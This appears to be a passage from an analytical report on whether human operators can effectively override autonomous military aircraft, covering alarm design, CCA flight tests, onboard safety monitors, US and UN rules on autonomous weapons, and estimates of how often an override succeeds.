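An alarm that sounds when something goes wrong is more useful than a reminder to look, but somebody has to decide when it should sound. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this choice by having air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers work through incidents in a proposed system where aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. Controllers found it hard to justify intervening early, when they had little evidence of a problem, and hard to intervene late, when the situation had already deteriorated. Dekker and Woods argue that an automatic alert has the same problem, because its threshold is typically too early or too late.

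Operators also learn to ignore an alarm whose threshold is set too early. Suppose a serious fault occurs once in 1,000 flight hours and the alarm always detects it, but also sounds falsely once every 10 hours. Only one alarm in 101 is then real, so an operator who dismisses them all will be right 99% of the time but will miss the serious fault.

Alarms also tend to catch only the faults that designers foresaw. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, such as an unexpected reading, from an exception, a judgement that whoever is handling the anomaly is not coping. A sensor can detect low oil pressure, but it is much harder to write a rule that detects when the software is responding to it badly.

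Designers can sometimes foresee a harmful result without foreseeing its cause. Nobody expected the Global Hawk's planning software to command a taxi speed of 155 knots, but an alarm for any planned taxi speed above 30 knots would have caught the error. Limits on height, speed and distance from a border could catch many other unexpected faults in the same way, if the aircraft's measurements are correct.

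### Tasks, shifts and displays

Scheduled tasks give the operator a reason to look at the aircraft, but too many can make performance worse. Clare reports in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* that more frequent prompts to review the plan degraded both operator and system performance. Hart gives the intervals in that experiment as 30, 45 and 120 seconds. With her own intervals of 10 to 30 minutes, people had so little to do that they made work for themselves.

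That extra work was associated with worse tracking. In Hart's experiment, for each additional percentage point of time that operators spent busy, the vehicles tracked their targets for about 0.6 percentage points less of the time. She thinks that operators were interrupting automation that tracked better when left alone. A scheduled task should therefore probably make operators compare the aircraft's height, fuel and position with the plan without requiring them to change anything. A check every ten minutes could catch a slow fault like the oil leak off Rota, where the engine shut down 26 minutes after the first fault codes, but it would be far too slow for the missile battery.

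Shorter shifts might help, but the evidence for them is only indirect. Attention in Hart's experiment fell until the third hour, so replacing the operator every two hours might avoid the worst of the decline, but she did not test this. Shorter shifts also mean more shift changes, and information can be lost at each one. A 30-hour flight needs two changes with 12-hour shifts and 14 with two-hour shifts. If each change had a 1% chance of losing an important fact (an invented figure), the total risk would rise from about 2% to 13%. Overlapping shifts would reduce that risk but require more staff.

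Olson and Sarter attribute the pilots' failures to poor feedback from the automation and to difficulty in predicting its behaviour. A display of what the aircraft will do next addresses this difficulty most directly, but the information also has to be easy to see. In a simulator study Olson describes, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page containing the evidence of an error still missed it because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

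Such a display might have saved the Watchkeeper at Boscombe Down. If it had shown that the software had recorded a landing and would push the nose down near the runway, the crew would have had a clear reason to abort. It would have been less useful on the Global Hawk lost near Lone Pine, whose flight computer was using a false bank angle. A prediction based on that angle would have shown the aircraft returning to level flight while it was rolling over.

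## Aircraft that turn a task into manoeuvres

A display can show what an aircraft will do next only if the aircraft's software has already computed it. With a stored route, the display can show the rest of the flight. After a task-level command, the software chooses the path as it goes and may change it whenever the sensors detect something new, so the display might show the next half-minute reliably, but not the next hour.

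Suppose an operator tells an aircraft to patrol a square of sea 40 km on each side. At 200 metres per second, it flies 60 km in five minutes, more than the length of the square's diagonal. Five minutes after the operator last looked, the aircraft could be almost anywhere in the square and heading in any direction.

The operator can try to use simulations and earlier flights to predict how the software will respond. But these predictions are least reliable in unusual situations, when an override is most likely to matter. The alternative is to constrain the software. If every part of the square is safe, the operator does not need to know where the aircraft is within it.

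The main example is the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a group that includes Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A. According to Stassis, the Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 overall. Even rare surprises would happen regularly in a fleet that large. For example, if the software made a dangerous choice once in 10,000 flight hours, and 500 aircraft each flew 200 hours a year, there would be about ten dangerous choices a year (the error rate and flight hours are invented).

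### Flight software and mission software

The Air Force divides a CCA's software into two parts. *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a set of Department of the Air Force briefing slides, shows the aircraft's manufacturer supplying "flight autonomy" for the primary flight functions and a separate company supplying "mission autonomy" for tactical decisions. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a set of common interface rules, defines how the two connect. Broadly, if an operator orders a patrol, the mission software might choose a left turn, and the flight software would then move the control surfaces to fly it.

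This separation should make overrides easier, because the aircraft may still be able to hold a heading when the mission software fails. But it doesn't protect against a fault in the flight software. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that General Atomics traced the loss to the autopilot's calculation of weight and centre of gravity. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the fault came from a newly designed, high-performance autopilot.

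An autopilot needs those values because they affect how strongly an aircraft responds to its control surfaces. With the wrong values, the autopilot may correct too much or too little. Switching off the mission software would not have removed this fault, and a command for a new heading would presumably have gone through the same autopilot. The Global Hawk lost near Lone Pine had a similar weakness. General Atomics changed the YFQ-42A's software and resumed flying.

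The separation also lets the Air Force change the mission software often. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* claims that updates need not affect airworthiness (an aircraft's fitness to fly safely). The 2025 slides claim only that the architecture minimises such effects. Even if an update doesn't affect airworthiness, it can change how the aircraft responds to the same command, so what an operator has learned about its behaviour may be out of date.

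An aircraft can even change programs during a flight. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the official web page for the interface rules, describes a YFQ-44A that switched in the air from Shield AI's Hivemind software to Anduril's Lattice. An operator who missed the switch would be predicting the behaviour of the wrong program. Modes inherited in a handover cause the same problem, and part of the remedy is the same. The display should show which program is in control, and which version.

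### What the flight tests show about override

In February 2026 a YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours under mission software from Collins Aerospace. According to a company statement reported in Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*, the crew enabled the autonomy mode from a ground console and a human operator sent mission-level commands. Oxford's *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program* (2026) adds that a single operator controlled the aircraft.

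Somebody had to switch the autonomy mode on, so the aircraft evidently had another way to fly, and the operator could probably have returned to it. But neither account describes the operator cancelling a task, rejecting a manoeuvre or switching the mode off in an emergency. Neither gives the number of commands, so the single operator could have directed the aircraft constantly over the four hours or given only a few instructions.

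Oxford also writes that the test paired the aircraft with crewed fighters, which is probably a mistake. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that crewed fighters first flew alongside the two CCA types in the summer of 2026, and that the fighters did not control them during those flights.

Fighter pilots practised first with the MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet used as a stand-in for a CCA. An F-22 pilot directed one over Nevada in October 2025. New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* describes that pilot as a supervisor who could intervene when necessary, but gives no example of an intervention. Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026) describes a second test, in which the Avenger flew to waypoints, patrolled and carried out simulated attacks on airborne threats at an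 F-22 pilot's command. This test is somewhat better evidence of control over the flight path, because a pilot who can send a waypoint can constrain the route much more tightly than one who can only order a patrol.

The October 2026 test was the first in which an F-22 pilot directed a real CCA, a single YFQ-44A. If the pilot sent several directives in turn, each new one may have replaced a task already under way, which would count as redirecting the aircraft. But the published accounts omit the manoeuvres, the software and whether the pilot had to stop the aircraft from doing something wrong. A useful test of override would report how long the aircraft took to abandon a task and what it did next.

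The Air Force bought the aircraft before it had such evidence. ExecutiveGov reports that Anduril and General Atomics received production contracts in June 2026, four months before the F-22 test. Buying early lets crews learn from real aircraft, but makes it more expensive to change the design if the controls prove inadequate.

Later tests have been more complicated. Stassis reported that CCAs flew in formation under Hivemind and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, 2026). Stassis then described a YFQ-42A firing an AMRAAM missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (*YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*, 2026). These tests show what the aircraft can do when a task goes as intended, but they are weak evidence about what happens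 when a task goes wrong, which is when an override matters.

Exercises may provide better evidence because crews have less control over events. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) describes several days of YFQ-44A flights from Creech Air Force Base, Nevada, some alongside crewed aircraft. Much of that exercise concerned refuelling, loading weapons and relaunching. AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* reports that Boeing's MQ-28, another uncrewed jet, took part in the multinational Valiant Shield exercise from 22 June to 1 July.

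The first large exercise for the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A was to be Emerald Flag in Florida. UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida* reports that four of the jets flew there from Nevada to practise with crewed fighters. The Air Force does not appear to have published how often operators intervened or whether their interventions worked.

### Commanding from a single-seat fighter

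The operator in the YFQ-42A test had no other aircraft to fly. An F-22 pilot has to fly a fighter, watch for threats and manage its weapons, so giving even a short command takes attention away from other urgent work.

In the October 2025 test, the pilot used a tablet. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* quotes Michael Atwood, a General Atomics vice president who had flown in a jet with such a device. He said it was "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone use its weapons, while thinking about where another aircraft was and what it would do. John Clark, then head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, said touch-based controls might be the fastest way to begin experimenting but might not be the final design. Both men's companies develop these controls, so they had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty. However, these are experts' impressions,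 and neither man gave a measurement such as the time needed to enter a command.

SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force* states that the February 2026 test replaced the tablet with a better interface. Air Force Times confirms that the test used new software and a different interface, but not that these replaced the tablet. A new interface could make commands quicker to enter without solving Atwood's problem, which was partly the difficulty of keeping track of two aircraft at once.

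Even the 9 seconds that NASA's pilots needed to enter autopilot settings may be too long for a fighter pilot in a hard turn, who might not be able to look down. The most urgent overrides should therefore need very little input, perhaps a single button on the stick that stops the task. More detailed changes can wait until the pilot is less busy, or be handed to a controller in another aircraft or on the ground.

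The F-22 also operates under very strict limits on radio emissions, which help it avoid detection but have made communication difficult even with other crewed aircraft, according to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*. A pilot near the enemy may have a working link and still hesitate to send an override, because the transmission could reveal the fighter's position. This favours controls that the pilot can set before the flight or that work on board the uncrewed aircraft without a new command.

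### Limiting what the software can choose

A boundary is the simplest of these controls. It can be an area the aircraft must stay inside, a zone it must avoid, or a minimum and maximum height. At 200 metres per second and a 60-degree bank, the aircraft in the patrol example has a turn radius of about 2.4 km. If onboard software takes half a second to react, the aircraft has to start turning about 2.5 km from the edge. That leaves a square with 35 km sides, or 77% of the area, where it can manoeuvre freely.

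If a person had to enforce the boundary instead, and took 30 seconds to notice the problem and command a turn, the aircraft would travel another 6 km before turning. It could therefore manoeuvre freely in only about 34% of the area.

Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* quotes Shield AI's claim that Hivemind can reroute around no-fly zones. If the program that chooses the path is also the only one that checks it against the boundaries, a single fault can make both functions fail. A check in the flight software would be more independent, though false navigation signals could still make it inaccurate. The Air Force's slides separate the two kinds of software but don't specify which enforces boundaries.

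A time limit restricts how long a mistaken task can continue. Suppose a patrol order expires after ten minutes unless the operator renews it, and the aircraft goes to a holding area when the order expires. If the link fails just after a mistaken order, the aircraft abandons the task within ten minutes. But a four-hour patrol would require more than 20 renewals, and the order might expire during a fight because the operator was too busy to renew it.

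Designers can also add approval points, where the software must wait for consent before taking certain steps. Leaving the patrol square to follow another aircraft is a good candidate, since little is lost if the aircraft stays inside while the operator decides. Once the pursuit is approved, the software might still choose a route past a missile battery, so the operator should approve a new boundary along with the new goal.

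A command to stop the task also needs a precise definition, because an aircraft can't simply stop. Entering a holding orbit might be safe over open sea but dangerous in formation, where the turn could take the aircraft across another's path. In formation, the command could mean moving away from the others and then holding. Crews have to know this sequence beforehand, or the aircraft's response will surprise them again.

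Reverting to a simple autopilot goes further, because the mission software no longer controls the aircraft. The aircraft then accepts only headings, heights and speeds, which makes it more predictable but leaves a person to choose them all. The test pilot in *A Rulebook for Surprises* had a heading ready for this purpose, and a fighter pilot should too. The autopilot must also be able to take over from whatever the mission software was doing. For example, an aircraft that is upside down in a steep dive needs an automatic recovery before a heading command is useful.

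### A monitor that can replace a command

An onboard safety monitor can act when a person would react too late or has no link to the aircraft. It checks each command from the mission software and replaces any unsafe one with a manoeuvre that its designers have tested. Engineers call this run-time assurance. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog present the standard for such systems as a way to fly highly autonomous aircraft safely, and trace their own work to automatic ground-collision avoidance for fighters.

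A typical monitor repeats these steps many times a second:

1. Read the aircraft's position, height, speed and attitude.
2. Take the mission software's next command, but don't pass it on yet.
3. Predict the aircraft's path if it obeys that command until the next check and then begins a safe manoeuvre, such as a climb or a turn away from a boundary.
4. Compare the whole path, including the manoeuvre, with the terrain, the boundaries and the predicted paths of other aircraft.
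5. If the path stays clear of them all by a set margin, pass the command to the flight software.
6. If it doesn't, discard the command and begin the safe manoeuvre immediately.
7. Return control to the mission software once its commands have passed the check for several seconds, and tell the operator what happened.

The monitor allows a command only after checking that the safe manoeuvre would still work afterwards. If it rejects the next command, the previous check has shown that the manoeuvre will work from the aircraft's present position. An aircraft that starts out safe therefore remains safe, provided the measurements and predictions are accurate. Nobody has to predict what the mission software will choose, so the Air Force can replace that software and keep the same monitor.

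Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, which means that it loses 100 metres of height every second. Its safe manoeuvre is a pull-up with a net upward acceleration of four times gravity. The height it loses during the pull-up is roughly

*h* = *v*² / (4*g*) × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 metres

where *v* is its speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With half a second for the system to react and a margin of 50 metres, the monitor has to intervene at about 240 metres. A person who took 10.75 seconds, like the pilots who edited waypoints in Kenny and Fern's experiment, would have to receive the warning at about 1,260 metres.

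The best evidence for such monitors comes from crewed fighters. The US Air Force has used automatic ground-collision avoidance on F-16s since 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. This is strong evidence that an automatic pull-up can work when a person can't act. Avoiding other aircraft is harder because, unlike the ground, they may turn unexpectedly during the safe manoeuvre.

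A monitor also depends on its sensors. If it used the same faulty navigator as the flight computer near Lone Pine, it would calculate the wrong path and could command a harmful manoeuvre. Avoiding one danger can also create another, for example when climbing away from a hill would take the aircraft into another's path. Designers have to rank these dangers in advance and decide whether the operator can override the resulting manoeuvre.

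The margin is also a compromise. A large one protects against prediction errors but makes the monitor interrupt legitimate low flying, and crews may then ask to switch the monitor off. Even a perfect monitor checks only for the harms its designers listed, so it would not stop an aircraft from patrolling the wrong area if the flight broke none of its rules.

### The X-62A and its safety pilots

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that software can fly with safety pilots on board. The pilots are central to how the Air Force tests software on the aircraft, and they can disconnect the software and fly by hand without needing a radio link. Mobility Engineering Technology nevertheless lists the X-62A among the aircraft on which Hivemind has supported "uncrewed flights".

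In September 2023 machine-learning software flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later announced that the aircraft had come within 2,000 feet of each other, flying nose to nose at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots did not need to disconnect the software during the dogfights. The team had made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, which would have been much riskier without a pilot ready to take over.

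This is good evidence that software can fly demanding manoeuvres in a real aircraft, but it doesn't show that an uncrewed one would be equally safe. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles per hour cover a gap of 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. The round trip through a geostationary satellite could use up nearly all of that time before a remote operator had reacted. A pilot on board can feel the aircraft begin to roll the wrong way, see the other jet without a camera, and use the controls without a radio link that could be jammed.

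Twenty-one flights are also too few to rule out occasional failures. Even if none had needed a takeover, the true takeover rate could plausibly be as high as 13% per flight, since a rate that high would still produce 21 flights in a row without one about 5% of the time. A fault that leads to a takeover on the X-62A might only end a test early, but on an uncrewed aircraft it could cause a crash if the monitor missed it and the operator's command arrived too late.

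The X-62A could still help to test such a monitor. If the aircraft were high enough for the delay to be safe, its safety pilots could let the monitor respond first and take over only if it failed. Each takeover would then count as a case where the monitor would have failed to protect an uncrewed aircraft.

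## Whether having an override amounts to human control

Almost everyone would agree that the X-62A's safety pilots control the aircraft, because they can override its software immediately. An operator who supervises six distant aircraft over a slow link also has an override, but may have little control over them. The difference matters because many military rules call for human judgement or control. Some of these rules concern safe flight and others the use of weapons, and only some are binding.

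### Rules for safe flight

Civil aviation rules mostly don't bind military aircraft. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that created ICAO, exempts them, though it requires governments to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft. ICAO's standard for command links therefore applies to a Global Hawk only if the government that flies it adopts the standard.

STANAG 4671 is NATO's airworthiness standard for fixed-wing unmanned aircraft that weigh between 150 and 20,000 kg at take-off. It requires a plan for a lost link, including automatic attempts to reconnect, and a means of emergency recovery. The means of recovery can be flight termination, a procedure that the crew command, or one that the aircraft starts by itself. Taken alone, the recovery requirement seems to allow a design in which the aircraft handles the emergency and the crew have no live override.

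The standard's first edition, from 2009, left out weapons release and "non-deterministic flight", in which nobody has fixed the flight path beforehand or the crew can't predict what the aircraft will do. A YFQ-44A on a patrol order fits that description fairly well, so the 2009 edition offers little help with the aircraft whose behaviour is hardest to predict. A NATO standard binds a member country only after that country adopts it.

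### Rules for using weapons

The main US rule on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current public version dates from 2023. It doesn't apply to unarmed aircraft, so it doesn't govern a Global Hawk's route. It covers armed aircraft such as the MQ-9, but its provisions deal with the use of force, so an MQ-9 crew could lose the ability to turn away from a border without anyone violating the directive.

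The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department deliberately left "appropriate" flexible. Just Security cites a 2016 US statement that the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 version also contains no such ban or requirement.

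The directive comes closest to describing an effective override when it defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This sets a time limit for intervening, which a list of commands would not. But the definition describes what designers intend. The directive gives no figure for how often operators must succeed, and it doesn't require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised.

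Under the 2012 version, if an unmanned aircraft lost communications, its semi-autonomous weapons could not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version has no separate clause on lost links. It counts jamming and degraded communications among the failures that designers must guard against, and it requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must stop or request more input from an operator.

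Suppose a commander authorises an armed aircraft to attack a radar between 14:00 and 14:30, and the link fails at 14:10. The time limit still allows an attack at 14:20, when nobody can call it off, even if an ambulance has since parked beside the radar. At 14:31 the aircraft has to stop because it can't get operator input. The definitions preserve part of the 2012 protection, because a weapon that picks its own targets after losing its link is autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, and so would normally need approval from senior officials.

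The directive's clearest call for an off switch applies only to AI. The directive repeats the department's ethical principles for AI, which include "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". An armed aircraft following an ordinary stored route would probably fall outside that principle, even if it behaved in unintended ways.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit these waivers, and noted that the directive doesn't cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones. A legislative text, AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, sets notification requirements for waivers. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons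 Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel voted in July to approve rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though the panel's approval alone doesn't make them law.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline was 3 September 2026, but no new version appears to be public. The memorandum also requires AI systems for national security to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This definition covers monitoring as well as intervention, but it sets no time limit.

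The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on. Who holds an override matters as much as whether one exists. Russian drone operators, for example, lost their link when SpaceX restricted Starlink over Ukraine.

A 2021 Pentagon memo, which carries less force than a directive, also lists six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This is worrying because an override only works if somebody is watching, but the sample was small and some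 projects were at an early stage, so it is weak evidence about any particular aircraft.

The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 (November 2024), which governs AI across the armed forces, similarly separates what staff must do from what they should do. It requires each major defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, for instance, but does not seem to require a live override on every system. An earlier British policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, and accepts that people can provide it by setting a system's limits beforehand.

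### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The international talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, also concern weapons rather than flight. The convention has 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that the convention's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's report sets out elements for a possible instrument but does not decide whether it would be binding.

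States had already allowed for different kinds of control. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, one of which is that people can interact with a weapon in various ways and at various stages of its life. A 2025 draft by the expert group's chair called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A government could read that phrase as requiring a live override or as allowing limits set before launch instead.

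The convention's review conference, held from 16 to 20 November 2026, left the matter unsettled. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), it gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

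More than 100 states supported a new treaty, but the convention works by consensus, so a few objections blocked it. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that Russia obstructed tighter limits and that the United States did not support binding rules.

Existing law still applies to these weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) lists the main duties as distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm and taking feasible precautions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions comes close to requiring an override, because it obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the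 protocol. Even for states that have, the words "becomes apparent" weaken the duty, since an operator who has no link to the aircraft or isn't monitoring it is unlikely to notice either problem.

### The case for control beforehand

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, count an override as direct control. A person who limits a patrol to a square of sea also controls where the aircraft can go, even if nobody watches it afterwards. Firlej and Taeihagh call this indirect control, because it depends on how far people can trust the system to perform as they expect.

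The US government has argued that an operator's direct control over a weapon can be formally complete yet involve little or no judgement. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to the UN expert group, which described an operator "reflexively pressing a button" to approve every strike that a weapon recommends. The delegation added that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation". A commander who programs a weapon to avoid hospitals has made a judgement that the weapon will carry out later.

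Supporters of a treaty also point to reflexive approval. Prompt Media lists it among the dangers of military AI, along with the shorter time that automation leaves for checking whether an attack is lawful. Supporters of a treaty treat it as a reason to restrict the weapons, whereas the US delegation treated it as a reason not to insist on a button. Both conclusions are consistent with the experiments on consent and veto, in which trained people approved actions they should have refused.

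In Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, says he could imagine AI choosing targets, but that people would need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". On this view, testing before the AI is used would provide much of the control that a live override would otherwise provide.

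Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a philosophical version in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that people can control a system without operating it directly, and that a person with a button may still lack control. They propose two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system, including the people who work with it, responds to the human reasons that should guide it and to the relevant facts.
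- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that they are morally responsible for its effects.

An RQ-4D pilot who switches off the automatic go-around before an icy landing can meet both conditions without sending another command. The Global Hawk that taxied at 155 knots met neither, because nobody had a reason for it to go that fast and nobody involved knew that it would.

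A weakness of the tracking condition is that people's reasons can conflict. If an aircraft is low on fuel near a border, its commander may want to save it by crossing, while the neighbouring country wants it kept out. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) later ranked reasons by how closely they connect to the system's behaviour, from general plans down to immediate intentions. The ranking helps to identify whose reasons the aircraft's behaviour tracks, but not whose it should track. The conditions can also be met to different degrees, and the philosophers don't specify how fully they must be met for control to be sufficient.

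Legal scholar Merel Ekelhof reaches a similar position from military practice, arguing in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that air forces already distribute control among many people. Intelligence staff, planners, lawyers and commanders may choose and check a target before the pilot takes off, and the pilot may release a weapon at coordinates without seeing what is there. Many crewed aircraft would not meet a rule requiring the last person in this process to have full control.

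When control is divided among different people, it can have gaps that nobody notices. For example, no one decided that the Global Hawk off Rota should have nowhere to land. Ekelhof explains where to look for human control, but someone still has to check that everyone's contributions together are enough to provide it.

The most serious problem with exercising control beforehand is that facts change. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original decision covers each tank separately. After 20 minutes at 30 km per hour, a tank could be anywhere within 10 km of where it was detected, an area of about 314 square kilometres.

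The same thing can happen to a flight boundary. Planners may check that a square of sea 40 km on each side is empty of ships before sending an aircraft to patrol at low altitude. A ferry at 20 knots could cross the square in just over an hour, so on a ten-hour patrol the check would be out of date for most of the flight.

Those who favour control before the flight can reply that planners should limit the flight to an hour, or have the aircraft detect ships and avoid them. Both are good answers when planners know which facts are likely to change. A live override is most useful for changes they didn't anticipate. But the operator has to recognise such a change, so the case for an override depends partly on how well operators can do so.

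### Responsibility without control

Prompt Media reports the UN's position that states and individuals remain responsible under international law, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Being responsible for a harm does not show that they could have prevented it.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human in an automated system may take the blame for a failure over which they had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the passengers. An override can make the problem worse, because investigators can say that the operator should have used it.

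The Grand Forks crash partly fits this description, since the accident board attributed it to errors two people made after a workstation froze. But the crew had more than an hour to act and a command that would probably have saved the aircraft, so they had more control than Elish's argument assumes.

Investigators could separate these cases by putting other trained crews in a simulator with the same displays and information. If 2 of 20 crews crashed, the original crew's performance would probably explain much of the accident. If 15 crashed, blaming the original crew would make little sense. The other crews must not already know about the accident, which may be difficult to ensure if it was well publicised.

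Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied air defence systems, some of which have had automatic modes for decades. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they argue that an operator needs to understand how the system chooses targets, understand the situation, and be able to question the system's choices. They argue that operators have often lacked this understanding and ability in practice, and that armed forces have gradually come to accept this diminished role as normal human control.

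Air defence is an extreme case because its operators may have only seconds to stop an attack, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, while many flight overrides allow minutes. Bode and Watts also concentrate on well-known failures, so their evidence can't show how often supervision succeeds. But having more time doesn't ensure that operators understand the situation. The Watchkeeper crew at Boscombe Down had almost a minute in which an abort should have worked, but they had no clear indication that they needed to abort.

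Both sides want limits and testing, and neither thinks that an uninformed person with a button provides control. Much of their disagreement is a factual one about how often planners foresee the dangers that arise, and how often an operator can deal with the others. The rest is moral, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) attributes the growing calls to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons to ethical concerns. Someone who believes that a person must make each decision to kill will object even if a machine makes fewer mistakes. This objection is much weaker against an unarmed aircraft that changes course by itself.

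### Estimating how often an override works

Resolving the factual part of the dispute requires knowing how likely an override is to prevent the harm when one is necessary. The table uses invented success rates for five steps. Each rate applies only if the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The link works | 0.99 |
| The operator notices the problem | 0.90 |
| The operator decides in time | 0.95 |
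| The aircraft accepts the command | 0.98 |
| The manoeuvre prevents the harm | 0.97 |

The probability that the whole override succeeds is

*P* = 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.80

No step fails more than one time in ten, yet the override fails about one time in five. By the same calculation, a perfect link would raise the override's chance of success only to 0.81, while halving the number of problems the operator misses would raise it to 0.85.

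Engineers usually measure these rates separately. They may test the link on one flight, the operator in a simulator and the aircraft's response on a test range. Multiplying the rates assumes that the failures are independent, but jamming can interrupt the link, overload the operator with alarms and corrupt the navigation data at the same time.

Suppose 10% of emergencies happen under attack and 90% in ordinary conditions. The rates below are also invented, but they average to the original rates.

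| Step | Ordinary conditions | Under attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link works | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The operator notices the problem | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| The operator decides in time | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| The aircraft accepts the command | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| The manoeuvre prevents the harm | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| **The whole override succeeds** | **0.92** | **0.17** | **0.85** |

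The override's true average success rate is 0.85, somewhat higher than simple multiplication gave, because the failures tend to occur together and several failures at once still defeat only one override. But under attack the override works about one time in six. A commander who knew only the average would rely on the override under attack, when it usually fails.

An override combined with limits set beforehand gives less protection if both can also fail for the same reason. If a fleet's software makes ten dangerous choices a year, an override that works 80% of the time leaves two uncorrected. Adding an onboard boundary that independently stops 90% of dangerous choices would reduce this to 0.2 a year, or one every five years. The reduction would be much smaller if the boundary and the operator's display both relied on the same false navigation signal, because neither would reveal the problem.

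### Testing an override

The US directive requires realistic testing, and further testing after changes to a system's software. It also assigns a senior official to oversee the development of minimum reliability thresholds for autonomy. The directive itself sets no such threshold and gives no method for testing whether an operator can override a flight in time.

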